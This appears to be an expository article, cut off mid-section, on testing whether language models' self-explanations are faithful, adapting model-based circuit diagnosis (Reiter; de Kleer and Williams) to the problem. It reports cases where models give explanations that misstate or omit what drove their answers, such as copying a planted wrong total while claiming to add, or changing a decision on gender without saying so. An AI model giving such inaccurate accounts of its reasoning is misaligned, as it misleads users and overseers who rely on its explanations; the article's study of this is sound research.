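# Testing Language Models' Explanations of Themselves with Model-Based Diagnosis

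## What would make a model's explanation of itself true?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a user asks why it gave an answer, the model will nearly always produce a self-explanation, which is text that gives reasons for its own answer. Self-explanations usually read well, and people in medicine, law and other fields use them to decide whether to rely on an answer. But the reasons in the text may not be what produced the answer.

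Computer scientists developed model-based diagnosis in the 1980s to find faulty parts in circuits. The method starts from assumptions that together predict how a device should behave, compares the prediction with what the device does, and works out which assumptions could be wrong. We can also derive predictions from a model's stated reasons, so the method might carry over to self-explanations. No published system appears to apply the full method in this way. The idea combines work from two literatures and is not yet an established technique.

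### Answering and explaining

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for every token that could follow the text so far. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which summarizes research on the inner workings of the company's Claude models, says that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes. The strategies encoded in these computations arose in training and were not written by programmers, and the developers do not understand most of them.

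When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the original question, the answer and the request for a reason become the new input, and the network predicts tokens as before. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calls this "simply another execution of the language model" and concludes that if the model cannot draw on information about how it produced the answer, such as its parameters or its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), its explanation cannot reflect that process at all.

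That conclusion depends on the "if". The same network produces both the answer and the explanation, and in a transformer, the usual design, the computation for each new token draws on intermediate results from earlier positions in the text. Some trace of how the answer arose may therefore be available to the model, and experiments would have to test whether the model uses it. Sarkar's description supports a weaker conclusion, that nothing in the procedure forces the explanation to depend on the computation behind the answer.

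Anthropic's researchers found that a model's explanation can differ from its computation. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path in the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the paths combine to give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such explanations to imitate. In another case the explanation matched. For the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it first took the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step inside the network too. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) treats the mismatch between explanation and computation as something further training might fix.

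Some self-explanations come before the answer and some after it. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before it answers; a post-hoc explanation follows the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the difference in symbols. Write x for the input, y for the answer, z for a post-hoc explanation and r for a chain of thought:

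- post-hoc explanation: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)
- chain of thought: r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r)

Each expression means that the model draws the item on the left from probabilities that depend on the items after the bar. The answer's probabilities can depend on the chain of thought r, so r can influence the answer. The post-hoc explanation z can't, because the model writes it after the answer. But r may not have influenced the answer, since the model might have given the same one anyway, and z may still be true, since an account can be accurate without having caused what it describes. In a summary of their paper *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues distinguish causing the answer from describing it accurately. They care mainly about accurate description because more capable models, they argue, will do more of their reasoning in a single pass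 through the network, before they write anything, so fewer explanations will have caused the answers they accompany.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what produced the output. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines an explanation as plausible if it convinces its readers, whether or not it is correct. Plausibility varies with the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms that convinces a layperson, although a doctor would see its flaw.

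Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. A model can give a wrong answer and still accurately describe the bad reasoning that led to it. Because developers train these models to produce coherent and helpful text, their explanations are likely to be plausible whether or not they are faithful, so plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness.

A faithful explanation can hardly list billions of computations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead ask for a simplified causal account that gets the important factors and the relations between them right. They set four criteria. The stated steps must make a difference to the answer (causal relevance), and the answer must depend on them rather than on an ulterior motive (causal dependence). The text must disclose every critical cause (completeness), and the reasoning must be valid (soundness).

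Soundness is an odd criterion to include in that list. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Barez and colleagues made procedural correctness part of the definition of faithful. In the revision, they concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but they still describe the four criteria as jointly necessary. An explanation can accurately report bad reasoning, so it seems better to leave soundness out of the definition of faithfulness.

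### Four claims in one explanation

Even without soundness, "faithful" is a coarse label for a whole explanation, because some of its claims may be true while others are false. Barez and colleagues use a school problem that illustrates this, in which a model must find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 cm from the Pythagorean theorem, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. An explanation like this can make four kinds of claims.

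1. *A factor mattered.* The lengths of the legs determined the answer. If so, a different leg should give a different perimeter.
2. *A factor did not matter.* Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that helps with hiring and explains that it did not consider gender. If so, the decision should stay the same when someone switches the applicant's gender.
3. *Nothing else mattered.* As long as the legs stay the same, no other change to the prompt should move the answer. Models seldom write this down, and readers tend to supply it for themselves.
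4. *Certain steps led to the answer.* The model obtained 13 and then used it in the sum. If so, replacing the 13 with another number partway through should change the total.

Different evidence refutes the claim that a factor mattered and the claim that it did not. One applicant whose result reliably flips with gender is enough to refute the claim that gender did not matter, whereas a hundred applicants whose results stay the same only make it more credible. One reliable change in the answer supports the claim that a factor did matter, but a series of edits without effect does not refute it, because the right edit may still be untried. The network may also reach the same answer another way after an edit. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12 left the answer at 12. The network can reach that result in several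 ways, so its success without the step does not quite prove that it did not use the step the first time.

If the triangle prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy the total, answer 32 cm, and present the last step as its own addition. That explanation gives a false reason, since adding the three sides makes 30 and cannot have produced 32. It also leaves out a real reason, the line in the prompt.

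The two errors can occur separately, and researchers disagree about how serious the omission is by itself. Barez and colleagues count the omission of a critical cause as a failure of faithfulness. In a direct reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that any short text about a large distributed computation has to leave things out, and that a missing cause may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. Much of this dispute is about whether an explanation implies that nothing else mattered. A researcher who tests that claim separately can report the omission without first deciding whether to call it unfaithful.

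Real cases are less clear-cut than the triangle example. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) estimated how much each piece of information in a medical exam question affected Claude's answers. The patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect, 0.32 on the paper's scale against 0.10 for the next largest. Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but always mentioned the patient's vital signs, whose effect was 0.07. The vital signs did have some effect, so calling them a false reason would be too strong, but a doctor who read the explanations would get the wrong idea of what had affected the answers most.

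### Why reading the text cannot settle it

Two models could write the same solution to the triangle problem, word for word, even if one worked out the sum and the other recalled the total from training. Their explanations would be identical, so even a careful reader couldn't tell which one was faithful.

Reading an explanation can sometimes show that it is false, but one with no visible inconsistencies could still be true or false. Barez and colleagues describe a solution that gives the hypotenuse as 16 and, a few lines later, uses 13 instead without comment. The written steps do not lead to the answer, so something outside them must have contributed to it.

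Finding out what an answer depends on requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of a system, with the rest left alone as far as possible, to see what follows. An intervention on a model's input to see whether the output changes is called a counterfactual edit. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues search for words that flip the model's prediction when inserted into the input, then check whether the explanation of the new prediction mentions any of them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy start from the explanation instead. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), they reason that if a model's explanation lists certain words as important to its prediction, the model should be unable to make that prediction without them.

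Experimenters can also intervene on the chain of thought or inside the network. Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When Anthropic's researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer became "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model was using the state as an intermediate step. Testing a claim about intermediate steps often requires this kind of access, because editing the question changes all the later steps at once.

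None of these experiments observes the decision process directly, so, as Sun points out, every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions. Herrewijnen and colleagues list ways in which these assumptions fail. The same prompt can give different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change a prediction. A model may still predict a review's sentiment after an experimenter deletes every word that expresses sentiment, perhaps because it falls back on what it absorbed in training. So when an edit has a surprising result, the explanation may be wrong, or the edit may not have done what the experimenter intended.

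### How much self-explanations are worth

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought alone should not count as an explanation of the model's behaviour. They cite evidence that models leave out things that changed their answers, and they argue that because a transformer does many things in parallel, a single narrative can follow at most one of the several routes that jointly produced the answer. They also worry about how people use these texts. When they had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, 21.7% of the papers rested a method or a safety argument on the text being a faithful account. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

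Their position is milder than their title suggests. They want a chain of thought verified before anyone relies on it as an explanation, but they would still use it for communication and monitoring. They take seriously the objection that a model cannot solve hard problems without writing out the steps, which would make the text part of the computation. They also accept that faithfulness may have to be judged task by task. They respond to the complaint that people rationalise too by arguing that one can check a professional's account against documents and licences, while readers often accept a chain of thought without a similar check.

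Mayne and colleagues argue that self-explanations carry usable information, because for all 18 models they tested, explanations helped an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. They do not claim that every explanation is faithful. In one case, GPT-5.2 reversed a moral decision when the genders in the story were swapped, but its explanations never mentioned gender.

These positions are compatible. An explanation can improve predictions on average and still contain a false claim in a particular case, and a user checking one answer wants to know which claim is false. In the triangle example, an experimenter might change the planted total from 32 to 34 and find that the model now answers 34. This result doesn't test the claim that the legs mattered. It is evidence against the claims that nothing else mattered and that the model got its total by adding three sides. Both claims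 could still be true if the test was at fault, for instance if the model would have changed its answer on a second run anyway.

With four claims and one edit, a person can work this out by hand. Longer explanations contain more claims, and a prediction may depend on several of them, so if it fails, we know only that at least one is false. Can we test the claims systematically to find which one is wrong? Engineers faced much the same problem with circuits, where any of several parts could cause a single wrong output.

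## How does model-based diagnosis find wrong assumptions?

Model-based diagnosis of a circuit tests assumptions of the form "this part works". An engineer writes down how the parts connect and what each part does when it works, and derives from this what the circuit should do.

Two papers in a 1987 issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* set out the method. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described the General Diagnostic Engine, a program for diagnosing digital circuits. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) supplied definitions and proofs. Many earlier diagnostic programs relied on experts' rules of thumb. Model-based diagnosis needs no record of past failures, so engineers can use it on a newly made device, as *Symbolic diagnosis and its formalisation* (Lucas, 1997) points out.

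De Kleer and Williams allow the parts to be processes or even steps in a logical inference, not just physical components. They also note that the same reasoning can find faults in a device or errors in a description. In troubleshooting, the description is taken as right, so a mismatch means that the device is faulty, whereas in science the thing under study is right by definition, so the description has to change. Checking a self-explanation is more like science, because what the language model does is taken as given and its account of itself may be false.

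### A circuit with one wrong output

The standard example is a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. Its inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

| Part | What it should compute | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier M1 | X = A × C | 6 |
| Multiplier M2 | Y = B × D | 6 |
| Multiplier M3 | Z = C × E | 6 |
| Adder A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| Adder A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

An engineer measures F as 10 and G as 12. A fault in M1 or A1 would explain these readings, but so would faults among M2, M3 and A2, the parts that produce G. The correct value of G therefore doesn't prove that those parts all work.

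The prediction that F is 12 assumes that A1, M1 and M2 all work. F is actually 10, so at least one of them is faulty. The set {A1, M1, M2} is therefore a conflict, which is a set of assumptions that cannot all be true given the observations. The prediction did not depend on A2 or M3, so the wrong value of F is no evidence against them.

Another conflict is easier to overlook because it involves the correct output, G. If A1 and M1 work, X is 6, and since F is 10, Y must be 4. If M3 also works, Z is 6, and if A2 works, G is 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is also a conflict. M2 is not part of it because we found Y by working backwards through A1, not from M2. This inference relies only on the equation F = X + Y, so it is valid even though electrical signals do not run backwards through an adder.

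Any larger set that contains a conflict is a conflict as well, so only the minimal ones are worth keeping. To find them, the General Diagnostic Engine stores each value it derives together with the smallest sets of assumptions from which the value follows. After both readings, it holds two values for X:

- X = 6, if M1 works
- X = 4, if A1 and M2 work, or if A1, A2 and M3 work

X cannot be both 6 and 4, so combining M1 with either set of assumptions that gives 4 produces a conflict. These are the same two conflicts as before. The stored values also show what a measurement of X would imply. A reading of 4 would prove that M1 is faulty, while a reading of 6 would rule out M1 as the only fault. Any other reading would mean that M1 and at least one other part are faulty.

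### From conflicts to diagnoses

To remove every contradiction, the engineer has to withdraw at least one assumption from each conflict. A1 belongs to both conflicts, so withdrawing the assumption that A1 works is enough. The same goes for M1. M2 belongs only to {A1, M1, M2}, so it needs a partner from {A1, A2, M1, M3}. A1 and M1 would each be enough without M2, which leaves A2 and M3 as useful partners. The minimal diagnoses are therefore:

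- {A1}
- {M1}
- {A2, M2}
- {M2, M3}

Each pair describes a way the device could have failed. If M2 outputs 4 instead of 6, F becomes 10. G would also become 10, unless M3 outputs 8 or A2 produces a sum that is 2 too high.

A candidate is any set of parts, minimal or not, that may be the faulty ones. Five parts give 2⁵ = 32 candidates at the start, including the empty set, which means nothing is wrong. The reading of F reduces these to 28, and the reading of G then reduces them to 27. These 27 are all the sets that contain at least one of the four minimal diagnoses, because adding parts to a diagnosis never brings a contradiction back. This is true only if the description is limited to correct behaviour.

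Most earlier model-based programs assumed a single fault. Under that assumption, the engineer only has to consider the parts that appear in every conflict, here A1 and M1. This shortcut rules out both pairs before anyone has evidence against them.

### Reiter's definitions and theorem

Reiter stated these ideas in first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. AB(c) means that component c is abnormal, and ¬AB(c) means that it is not. The rule for multipliers is that if m is a multiplier and ¬AB(m) holds, the output of m is the product of its inputs. If M1 is abnormal, the rule does not apply and nothing follows about X.

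- A *system* is a pair (SD, COMPONENTS). SD, the system description, is a set of logical sentences, and COMPONENTS is a finite set of names for the parts.
- An *observation*, OBS, is a finite set of logical sentences, for example F = 10 and G = 12.
- A *conflict set* is a set of components {c₁, …, cₖ} for which SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₖ)} is inconsistent.
- A *diagnosis* is a minimal set Δ of components for which SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c in COMPONENTS but not in Δ} is consistent.

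The sign ∪ combines the statements into one collection, and a collection is inconsistent if its statements cannot all be true. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of Δ would suffice. {A2, M2} is minimal even though {A1} has fewer members, because {A1} is not part of {A2, M2}. Without this requirement, "everything is broken" would nearly always count as a diagnosis.

If the observations (OBS) agree with the assumption that every part works, the empty set is the only diagnosis. A diagnosis exists only if the system description (SD) and OBS are consistent with each other. If they contradict each other, withdrawing assumptions that parts work cannot remove the contradiction, so the mistake must be in SD or OBS.

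By Reiter's main theorem, Δ is a diagnosis if and only if it is a minimal hitting set for the collection of conflict sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them.

In outline, the proof lets Δ be any set of parts to withdraw and calls the other parts the remainder. If Δ contains no part of some conflict, that conflict lies wholly inside the remainder, so the remainder cannot all work and the contradiction stays. If Δ hits every conflict, the remainder cannot be a conflict, because it shares no part with Δ. So the withdrawals that restore consistency are the ones that hit every conflict, and the minimal ones among them are the diagnoses. The definition also says that the parts in Δ are abnormal, not just that they are no longer assumed to work. Reiter shows that this follows from minimality, because if some part of Δ could still be normal, Δ would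 not have needed to include it.

Conversely, the minimal conflicts are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal diagnoses, as Stern, Kalech and colleagues (2012) show in *Exploring the Duality in Conflict-Directed Model-Based Diagnosis*. In the circuit, the minimal diagnoses are {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. A set that hits all four must contain A1, M1, and either M2 or both A2 and M3, so the minimal hitting sets are the two conflicts, {A1, M1, M2} and {A1, A2, M1, M3}.

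The theorem refers to all the conflicts, and a program that finds only some of them will list too many diagnoses. Someone who knew only {A1, M1, M2} would accept {M2} as a diagnosis, although it is inconsistent with the reading of G. De Kleer and Williams accept this risk because missing conflicts can leave wrong candidates in place but never eliminate the right one.

A new measurement can rule out every existing diagnosis. In Reiter's example, the engineer measures Y and gets 5. {A1} and {M1} both predict 6, and the two pairs both predict 4, so the result rules out all four. Four sets of three faulty parts replace them. Each contains M2, either A1 or M1 to account for F, and either A2 or M3 to account for G. Reiter proves that if every old diagnosis made a definite prediction about the measurement, each new diagnosis is formed by adding parts to an old one whose prediction was wrong.

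### The hitting-set tree

A person can find the hitting sets of a five-part system by inspection, but larger systems need an algorithm. If a system had 1,000 parts and its smallest diagnosis had five members, trying sets in order of size would require ruling out about 41 billion sets of four first. Stern and colleagues note that finding all minimal conflicts and computing the smallest hitting sets are both hard in general, and that the work can grow very quickly with the size of the system.

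Reiter's algorithm builds a tree with one conflict at the root, say {A1, M1, M2}, and a branch for each member. At the end of each branch, it looks for a conflict that contains none of the parts on the path so far. If it finds one, it places that conflict there and branches again. If there is none, the parts on the path form a hitting set.

- *A1*: every conflict contains A1, so {A1} is a diagnosis.
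- *M1*: every conflict contains M1, so {M1} is a diagnosis.
- *M2*: the conflict {A1, A2, M1, M3} does not contain M2, so four branches follow. Those for A1 and M1 stop at once, because they lead to supersets of diagnoses that the algorithm has already found. Those for A2 and M3 give {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}.

The algorithm completes each level before it starts the next, so it finds diagnoses with fewer faults first. An engineer who considers four simultaneous faults absurd can stop after three levels. The algorithm also finds conflicts as it goes, so it doesn't need a list of them beforehand. At each new point it calls a theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions, to check whether all the parts off the path could be working. If they could not, the prover returns a conflict among them. These calls take the most computation, so Reiter added rules for cutting branches to reduce their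 number.

*A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, 1989) shows that one of these rules was faulty. Its counterexample uses the sets {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, whose minimal hitting sets are {a, b} and {b, c}. The algorithm starts from the set {a, b} and reaches the hitting set {a, b} by two paths, choosing a and then b, or b and then a. It closes the second path as a duplicate. Later it reaches the set {b}. Because {b} is a subset of {a, b}, the algorithm could have started from {b} instead, so it cuts the whole branch that begins with a. This removes the only remaining path to {a, b}, and the algorithm fails to return that hitting set.

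The correction makes both paths lead to one shared point, which turns the tree into a graph. That point stays in the graph as long as any path still reaches it. The problem arises only if the prover returns non-minimal conflicts, but Reiter meant the algorithm to handle those.

### Choosing the next measurement

Four minimal diagnoses remain after the readings of F and G, and the engineer could measure X, Y or Z next. Reiter proved what follows from a new measurement but gave no rule for choosing which measurement to make. De Kleer and Williams gave a rule that uses probabilities.

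The calculation starts with the probability that each part is faulty, which is 0.01 for every part in the example. If parts fail independently, the probability of a candidate is the product of 0.01 for each faulty part and 0.99 for each working part. For {A1} it is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. For {A2, M2} it is 0.01² × 0.99³, which is 99 times smaller.

A good measurement should leave as little uncertainty as possible about which candidate is the true one. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means the sum over all candidates. H is zero when one candidate has all the probability and largest when all are equally probable. Since the result of a measurement isn't known in advance, the engine computes the average entropy over the possible results. It looks only one measurement ahead, because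 evaluating whole sequences of measurements would take too long.

After some algebra, the choice comes down to the measurement with the lowest cost:

cost(x) = 1 + Σₖ p(x = vₖ) ln p(x = vₖ) + p(U) ln m

- x is a quantity the engineer could measure, such as G.
- v₁, …, vₘ are the values x could have, and m is their number, 16 in the example. The sum runs over all of them.
- U is the set of candidates that predict no value for x, and p(U) is their total probability.
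- p(x = vₖ) is the probability of reading vₖ. It equals p(Sₖ) + p(U)/m, where Sₖ is the set of candidates that predict vₖ and p(Sₖ) is their total probability. Candidates that make no prediction thus spread their probability evenly over all m values.

The sum over the readings, with its sign reversed, is the uncertainty about what the meter will show. Of that uncertainty, p(U) ln m would remain even if the engineer knew the true candidate, because candidates in U don't predict a value. The rest is what the engineer can expect to learn about the candidates, and the cost is 1 minus this amount. A measurement with a cost of 1 is useless. If there are only two candidates, and they are equally probable and predict different values, the cost is 1 + ln 0.5, or about 0.31.

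In simple cases, the formula's results match common sense. De Kleer and Williams apply it to a chain of four inverters, parts that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. When the chain's output is wrong, the score is 0.45 for measuring after the first inverter, 0.31 after the second and 0.44 after the third. The lowest score marks the best place to measure, which here is the middle. If the first inverter is more likely to fail than the others, the best place to measure moves towards it.

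### Five measurements and a misleading 0.942

De Kleer and Williams demonstrate the rule on an awkward double fault. M2 puts out 2 too little and A2 puts out 2 too much, so the errors cancel at G. The engine knows only the inputs at first. These are the costs they report, with the lowest in each column marking the next measurement:

| Quantity | At the start | After F = 10 | After G = 12 | After X = 6 | After Y = 4 |
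|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0.88 | 0.28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Z | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

At the start, the most probable candidate is that nothing is wrong, with a probability of 0.951, and we expect to learn little from any measurement. F and G are slightly better to measure than the rest because each depends on three parts, so more could have gone wrong.

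The measured value of F is 10. A1, M1 and M2 now each have a probability of 0.323 of being the only fault. G should be 12 if A1 or M1 is faulty, and 10 if M2 is. Counting only these three candidates, the score for measuring G (lower is better) is 1 + ⅔ ln ⅔ + ⅓ ln ⅓, or about 0.36. Including the less probable candidates lowers it to 0.28. Measuring Z would be nearly pointless, since Z should be 6 whichever of the three is faulty.

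G is 12, which rules out M2 as the only fault. This eliminates only one of 28 candidates, but that candidate had about a third of the probability. A1 and M1 now have a probability of 0.478 each. X should be 6 if A1 is faulty but 4 if M1 is.

X is 6, and the probability of {A1} rises to 0.942. The next six candidates are pairs with probabilities below 0.01 each, and one of them, {A2, M2}, is the true fault. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability comes close to a threshold such as 0.9. An engineer who followed this suggestion would stop here and replace A1, even though it works.

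If the engineer carries on, Y is a slightly better measurement than Z, with a score of 0.90 against 0.94 (lower is better), though neither is promising. Y turns out to be 4. This rules out the leading diagnosis, that only A1 is faulty, because Y would then have been 6. M2 must be faulty, and so must A2 or M3, because otherwise G would be 10. Z should be 6 if A2 is faulty and M3 works, or 8 if M3 is faulty and A2 works. (The formula gives a score of about 0.28 for measuring Z, so the printed 0.141 seems to be a mistake.) Z turns out to be 6, which leaves {A2, M2} with a probability of 0.970. The remaining 0.03 belongs to larger sets that contain both parts.

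The engine's conclusion followed from its assumptions. Most circuits with these readings of F, G and X would have a single fault in A1, and de Kleer and Williams describe their example as unusual. They also advise a higher threshold when a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences, but that might not have helped here. They calculated their published probabilities from G onwards with a shortcut that replaces a factor of 1/m with 1 for candidates that make no prediction. Without the shortcut, the probability of {A1} would have reached about 0.996, so the engine would have wrongly accepted it even with a threshold of 0.99.

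The result also depends on the initial probabilities. If each part had a 0.1 chance of being faulty, the same three readings would give {A1} a probability of only 0.56 with the shortcut. Without the shortcut, the probability would be about 0.96, because the full formula assigns only a 1-in-16 chance to each correct reading that depends on a faulty part. Manufacturers can estimate initial probabilities for circuit parts far more easily than anyone could for the sentences of an explanation.

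### What the method takes for granted

De Kleer and Williams state most of their presuppositions openly.

- *Measuring does not disturb the device.* A reading of X leaves X and everything else as it was.
- *Behaviour does not vary over time.* A quantity that was 6 a minute ago is still 6. This excludes parts with memory and faults that come and go, which is a serious restriction for language models whose answers vary from run to run.
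- *Faults are independent.* A fault in M2 does not make a fault in A2 any more likely. The authors say that they could drop this presupposition, but only with large amounts of data on which faults occur together.
- *A faulty part's output carries no information.* If a candidate predicts no value for a quantity, all m values are equally probable. De Kleer and Williams call this estimate "suspect" but expect it to do little harm, because the candidates it affects are mostly improbable ones.

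The assumption that components fail independently matters most in the example. If one power surge could damage M2 and A2 together, the initial probability of {A2, M2} should be far higher than 0.0001, and the engineer would have had reason to measure Y earlier.

The method also assumes that the system description is right and that the list of parts is complete. Reiter acknowledges that his theory cannot handle an accidental connection between two wires, because it needs a fixed list of everything that might fail, made in advance. If the true cause is missing from the list, the method will wrongly identify something on the list as the cause. An engineer who thinks of the missing item can sometimes add it, for instance by listing "there is no short circuit here" as another assumption.

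### Why a correct reading does not clear a part

De Kleer and Williams infer a fault when a measured value differs from the predicted one, but they never take a match as proof that the parts work. Errors can cancel, which is why G had the correct value here even though two of the three parts that produce it (A2, M2 and M3) were faulty. A part can also be faulty without affecting the output for the current inputs. De Kleer and Williams give the example of an inverter whose output is stuck at 1. It correctly puts out a 1 when given a 0, so only an input of 1 would expose the fault.

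A reading that matches its predicted value can still change the probabilities. The reading X = 6 is certain if M1 works but has only a 1 in 16 chance if M1 is faulty and its output is random, so under the full formula it is strong evidence that M1 works. The shortcut ignores this evidence. In the published run, M1 therefore ends with the same 0.01 chance of being faulty that it started with. Without the shortcut, that chance would be about 0.0006.

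Later researchers have tried to make more use of correct results. *Integrating multiple observation sets into consistency-based diagnosis* (2021) combines observations from several runs of a system and adds spectrum-based fault localization, a software-testing technique that ranks the parts of a program by how often they take part in failing and in successful runs. Runs that produce no conflict can then still help to separate likely faults from unlikely ones. Because the ranking is statistical, it cannot prove that a part is sound.

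### Adding knowledge of how parts fail

The description so far covers only correct behaviour, so it allows a faulty part to do anything. Engineers often know something about how a part behaves when it is faulty, and a statement of that behaviour is called a fault model. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) shows that adding fault models changes the logic.

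One example is a circuit of two inverters in a row. The input is 0, so the output should be 0, but it is 1. Without fault models, there are three candidates: the first inverter is faulty, the second is, or both are. If the fault models allow an inverter to fail only by being stuck at 0 or by passing its input through unchanged, the third candidate can be ruled out. A faulty second inverter could not be stuck at 0, because the output is 1, so it would have to be passing through a 1 from the first inverter. The first inverter would then be working correctly, since its input is 0 and either fault would make it output 0. Therefore, exactly one inverter is faulty.

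This breaks the rule that adding parts to a diagnosis always gives another candidate. The minimal diagnoses are the same as before, but they no longer describe everything that could be wrong. De Kleer and colleagues prove that minimal diagnoses do this only when every minimal conflict consists entirely of assumptions that parts work. With fault models, a conflict can also contain the assumption that a part is faulty. In the example, "both inverters are faulty" is a conflict.

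As a replacement they propose kernel diagnoses. In a kernel diagnosis, some parts are faulty, some are sound, and the others are left open because their state makes no difference. It specifies the state of no more parts than necessary. For the circuit with multipliers and adders, they try a strict model in which "faulty" means that a part is giving a wrong result right now. The four minimal diagnoses stay the same, but six kernel diagnoses are needed to cover all the possibilities. In one of them, A1 is faulty, A2, M2 and M3 work, and M1 is left open.

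Under the strict model, a correct reading can show that a part is working, but only for the current inputs. If M2 and M3 are giving the right results, then Y + Z is 12. G shows 12, so A2 is also giving the right result. An adder that fails on larger numbers would still pass this test, so the engineer would have to repeat it after every change of input.

Treating an incomplete list of faults as complete is risky, so a later program, Sherlock, also gives every part an "unknown" way of failing, with a very small probability and no restriction on what the part does. Sherlock therefore considers known faults first, but can still conclude that a part failed in a way nobody has described.

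### Consistency or explanation

All the diagnoses so far are consistency-based: they remove the contradiction between description and observation, and that is all they have to do. {M1} says that M1 is faulty but not how, so nobody can derive from it that F will be 10. Abductive diagnosis sets a higher standard, requiring that the diagnosis, together with the description and the inputs, entail the observed outputs. Write H for the hypothesis about which parts are faulty, and in what way:

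- consistency-based: SD, H and OBS can all be true together
- abductive: SD, H and the inputs logically imply the outputs

Lucas gives an objection to the weaker standard. Suppose the description of an electrical device includes its plug. If the device runs but gives wrong results, assuming the plug is faulty may remove the contradiction, because the description predicts nothing about a device without power. A faulty plug then counts as a diagnosis, which is absurd because the device was running. Lucas cites the term "excuses" for such diagnoses, because they may not explain what caused the wrong results.

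Abductive diagnosis would rule out the plug, since a dead device does not produce wrong results. But it needs a model of every way each part can fail. In the lecture *Model-based Diagnosis*, Williams (2004) warns that such models are often incomplete, which can lead the diagnosis to rule out a faulty part. The lecture's examples of novel failures include the losses of the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander.

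The circuit shows how this can happen. Suppose the engineers know of only one kind of fault, in which a part's output is 2 too low. A fault in A1 alone or M1 alone would then give the observed values, F = 10 and G = 12. A fault in both A2 and M2 would give G = 4 + 6 − 2 = 8, so abductive diagnosis rejects that pair. But in the run that de Kleer and Williams describe, A2 and M2 were in fact the faulty parts, and A2's output was 2 too high. Consistency-based diagnosis would have kept the pair, along with three wrong diagnoses.

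## What has diagnosis already done for explaining classifiers?

Researchers have already applied Reiter's theorem to machine learning in a field called formal explainability, which uses logic to prove which parts of an input were enough to determine a model's prediction. Most of the work concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "accept" and "reject". A separate program, not the classifier itself, derives the explanation from a complete logical description of the classifier.

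The field grew out of dissatisfaction with popular methods that use samples to estimate how much each input feature matters. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) objects that these methods offer no guarantees. He cites an explanation of a bank's decision that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one.

### "Why?" and "why not?"

Suppose a bank's classifier checks three features of an application:

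1. The applicant has been bankrupt.
2. The applicant has a low income.
3. The applicant has large debts.

The classifier rejects an application if feature 1 holds, or if features 2 and 3 both hold. All three hold for one applicant, so it rejects that application.

An abductive explanation answers the question "why?". It is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. As with diagnoses, "minimal" means that no proper subset is enough. The applicant's abductive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}.

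A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not something else?". It is a smallest set of features for which some change, with all other features left alone, alters the prediction. Going through every possible edit shows which sets qualify:

| Features changed | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | reject |
| 2 | reject |
| 3 | reject |
| 1 and 2 | accept |
| 1 and 3 | accept |
| 2 and 3 | reject |
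| 1, 2 and 3 | accept |

The contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. No single edit changes the decision, so someone who tested one factor at a time would find no cause, even though the applicant had two separate grounds for rejection, each sufficient on its own. "The bank rejected you because of the bankruptcy" is therefore true if it means that the bankruptcy was enough for rejection, but not if it means that the bank would have accepted the applicant without it.

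In symbols, let v be the input, c its class, and κ(x) the class that the classifier gives to any input x.

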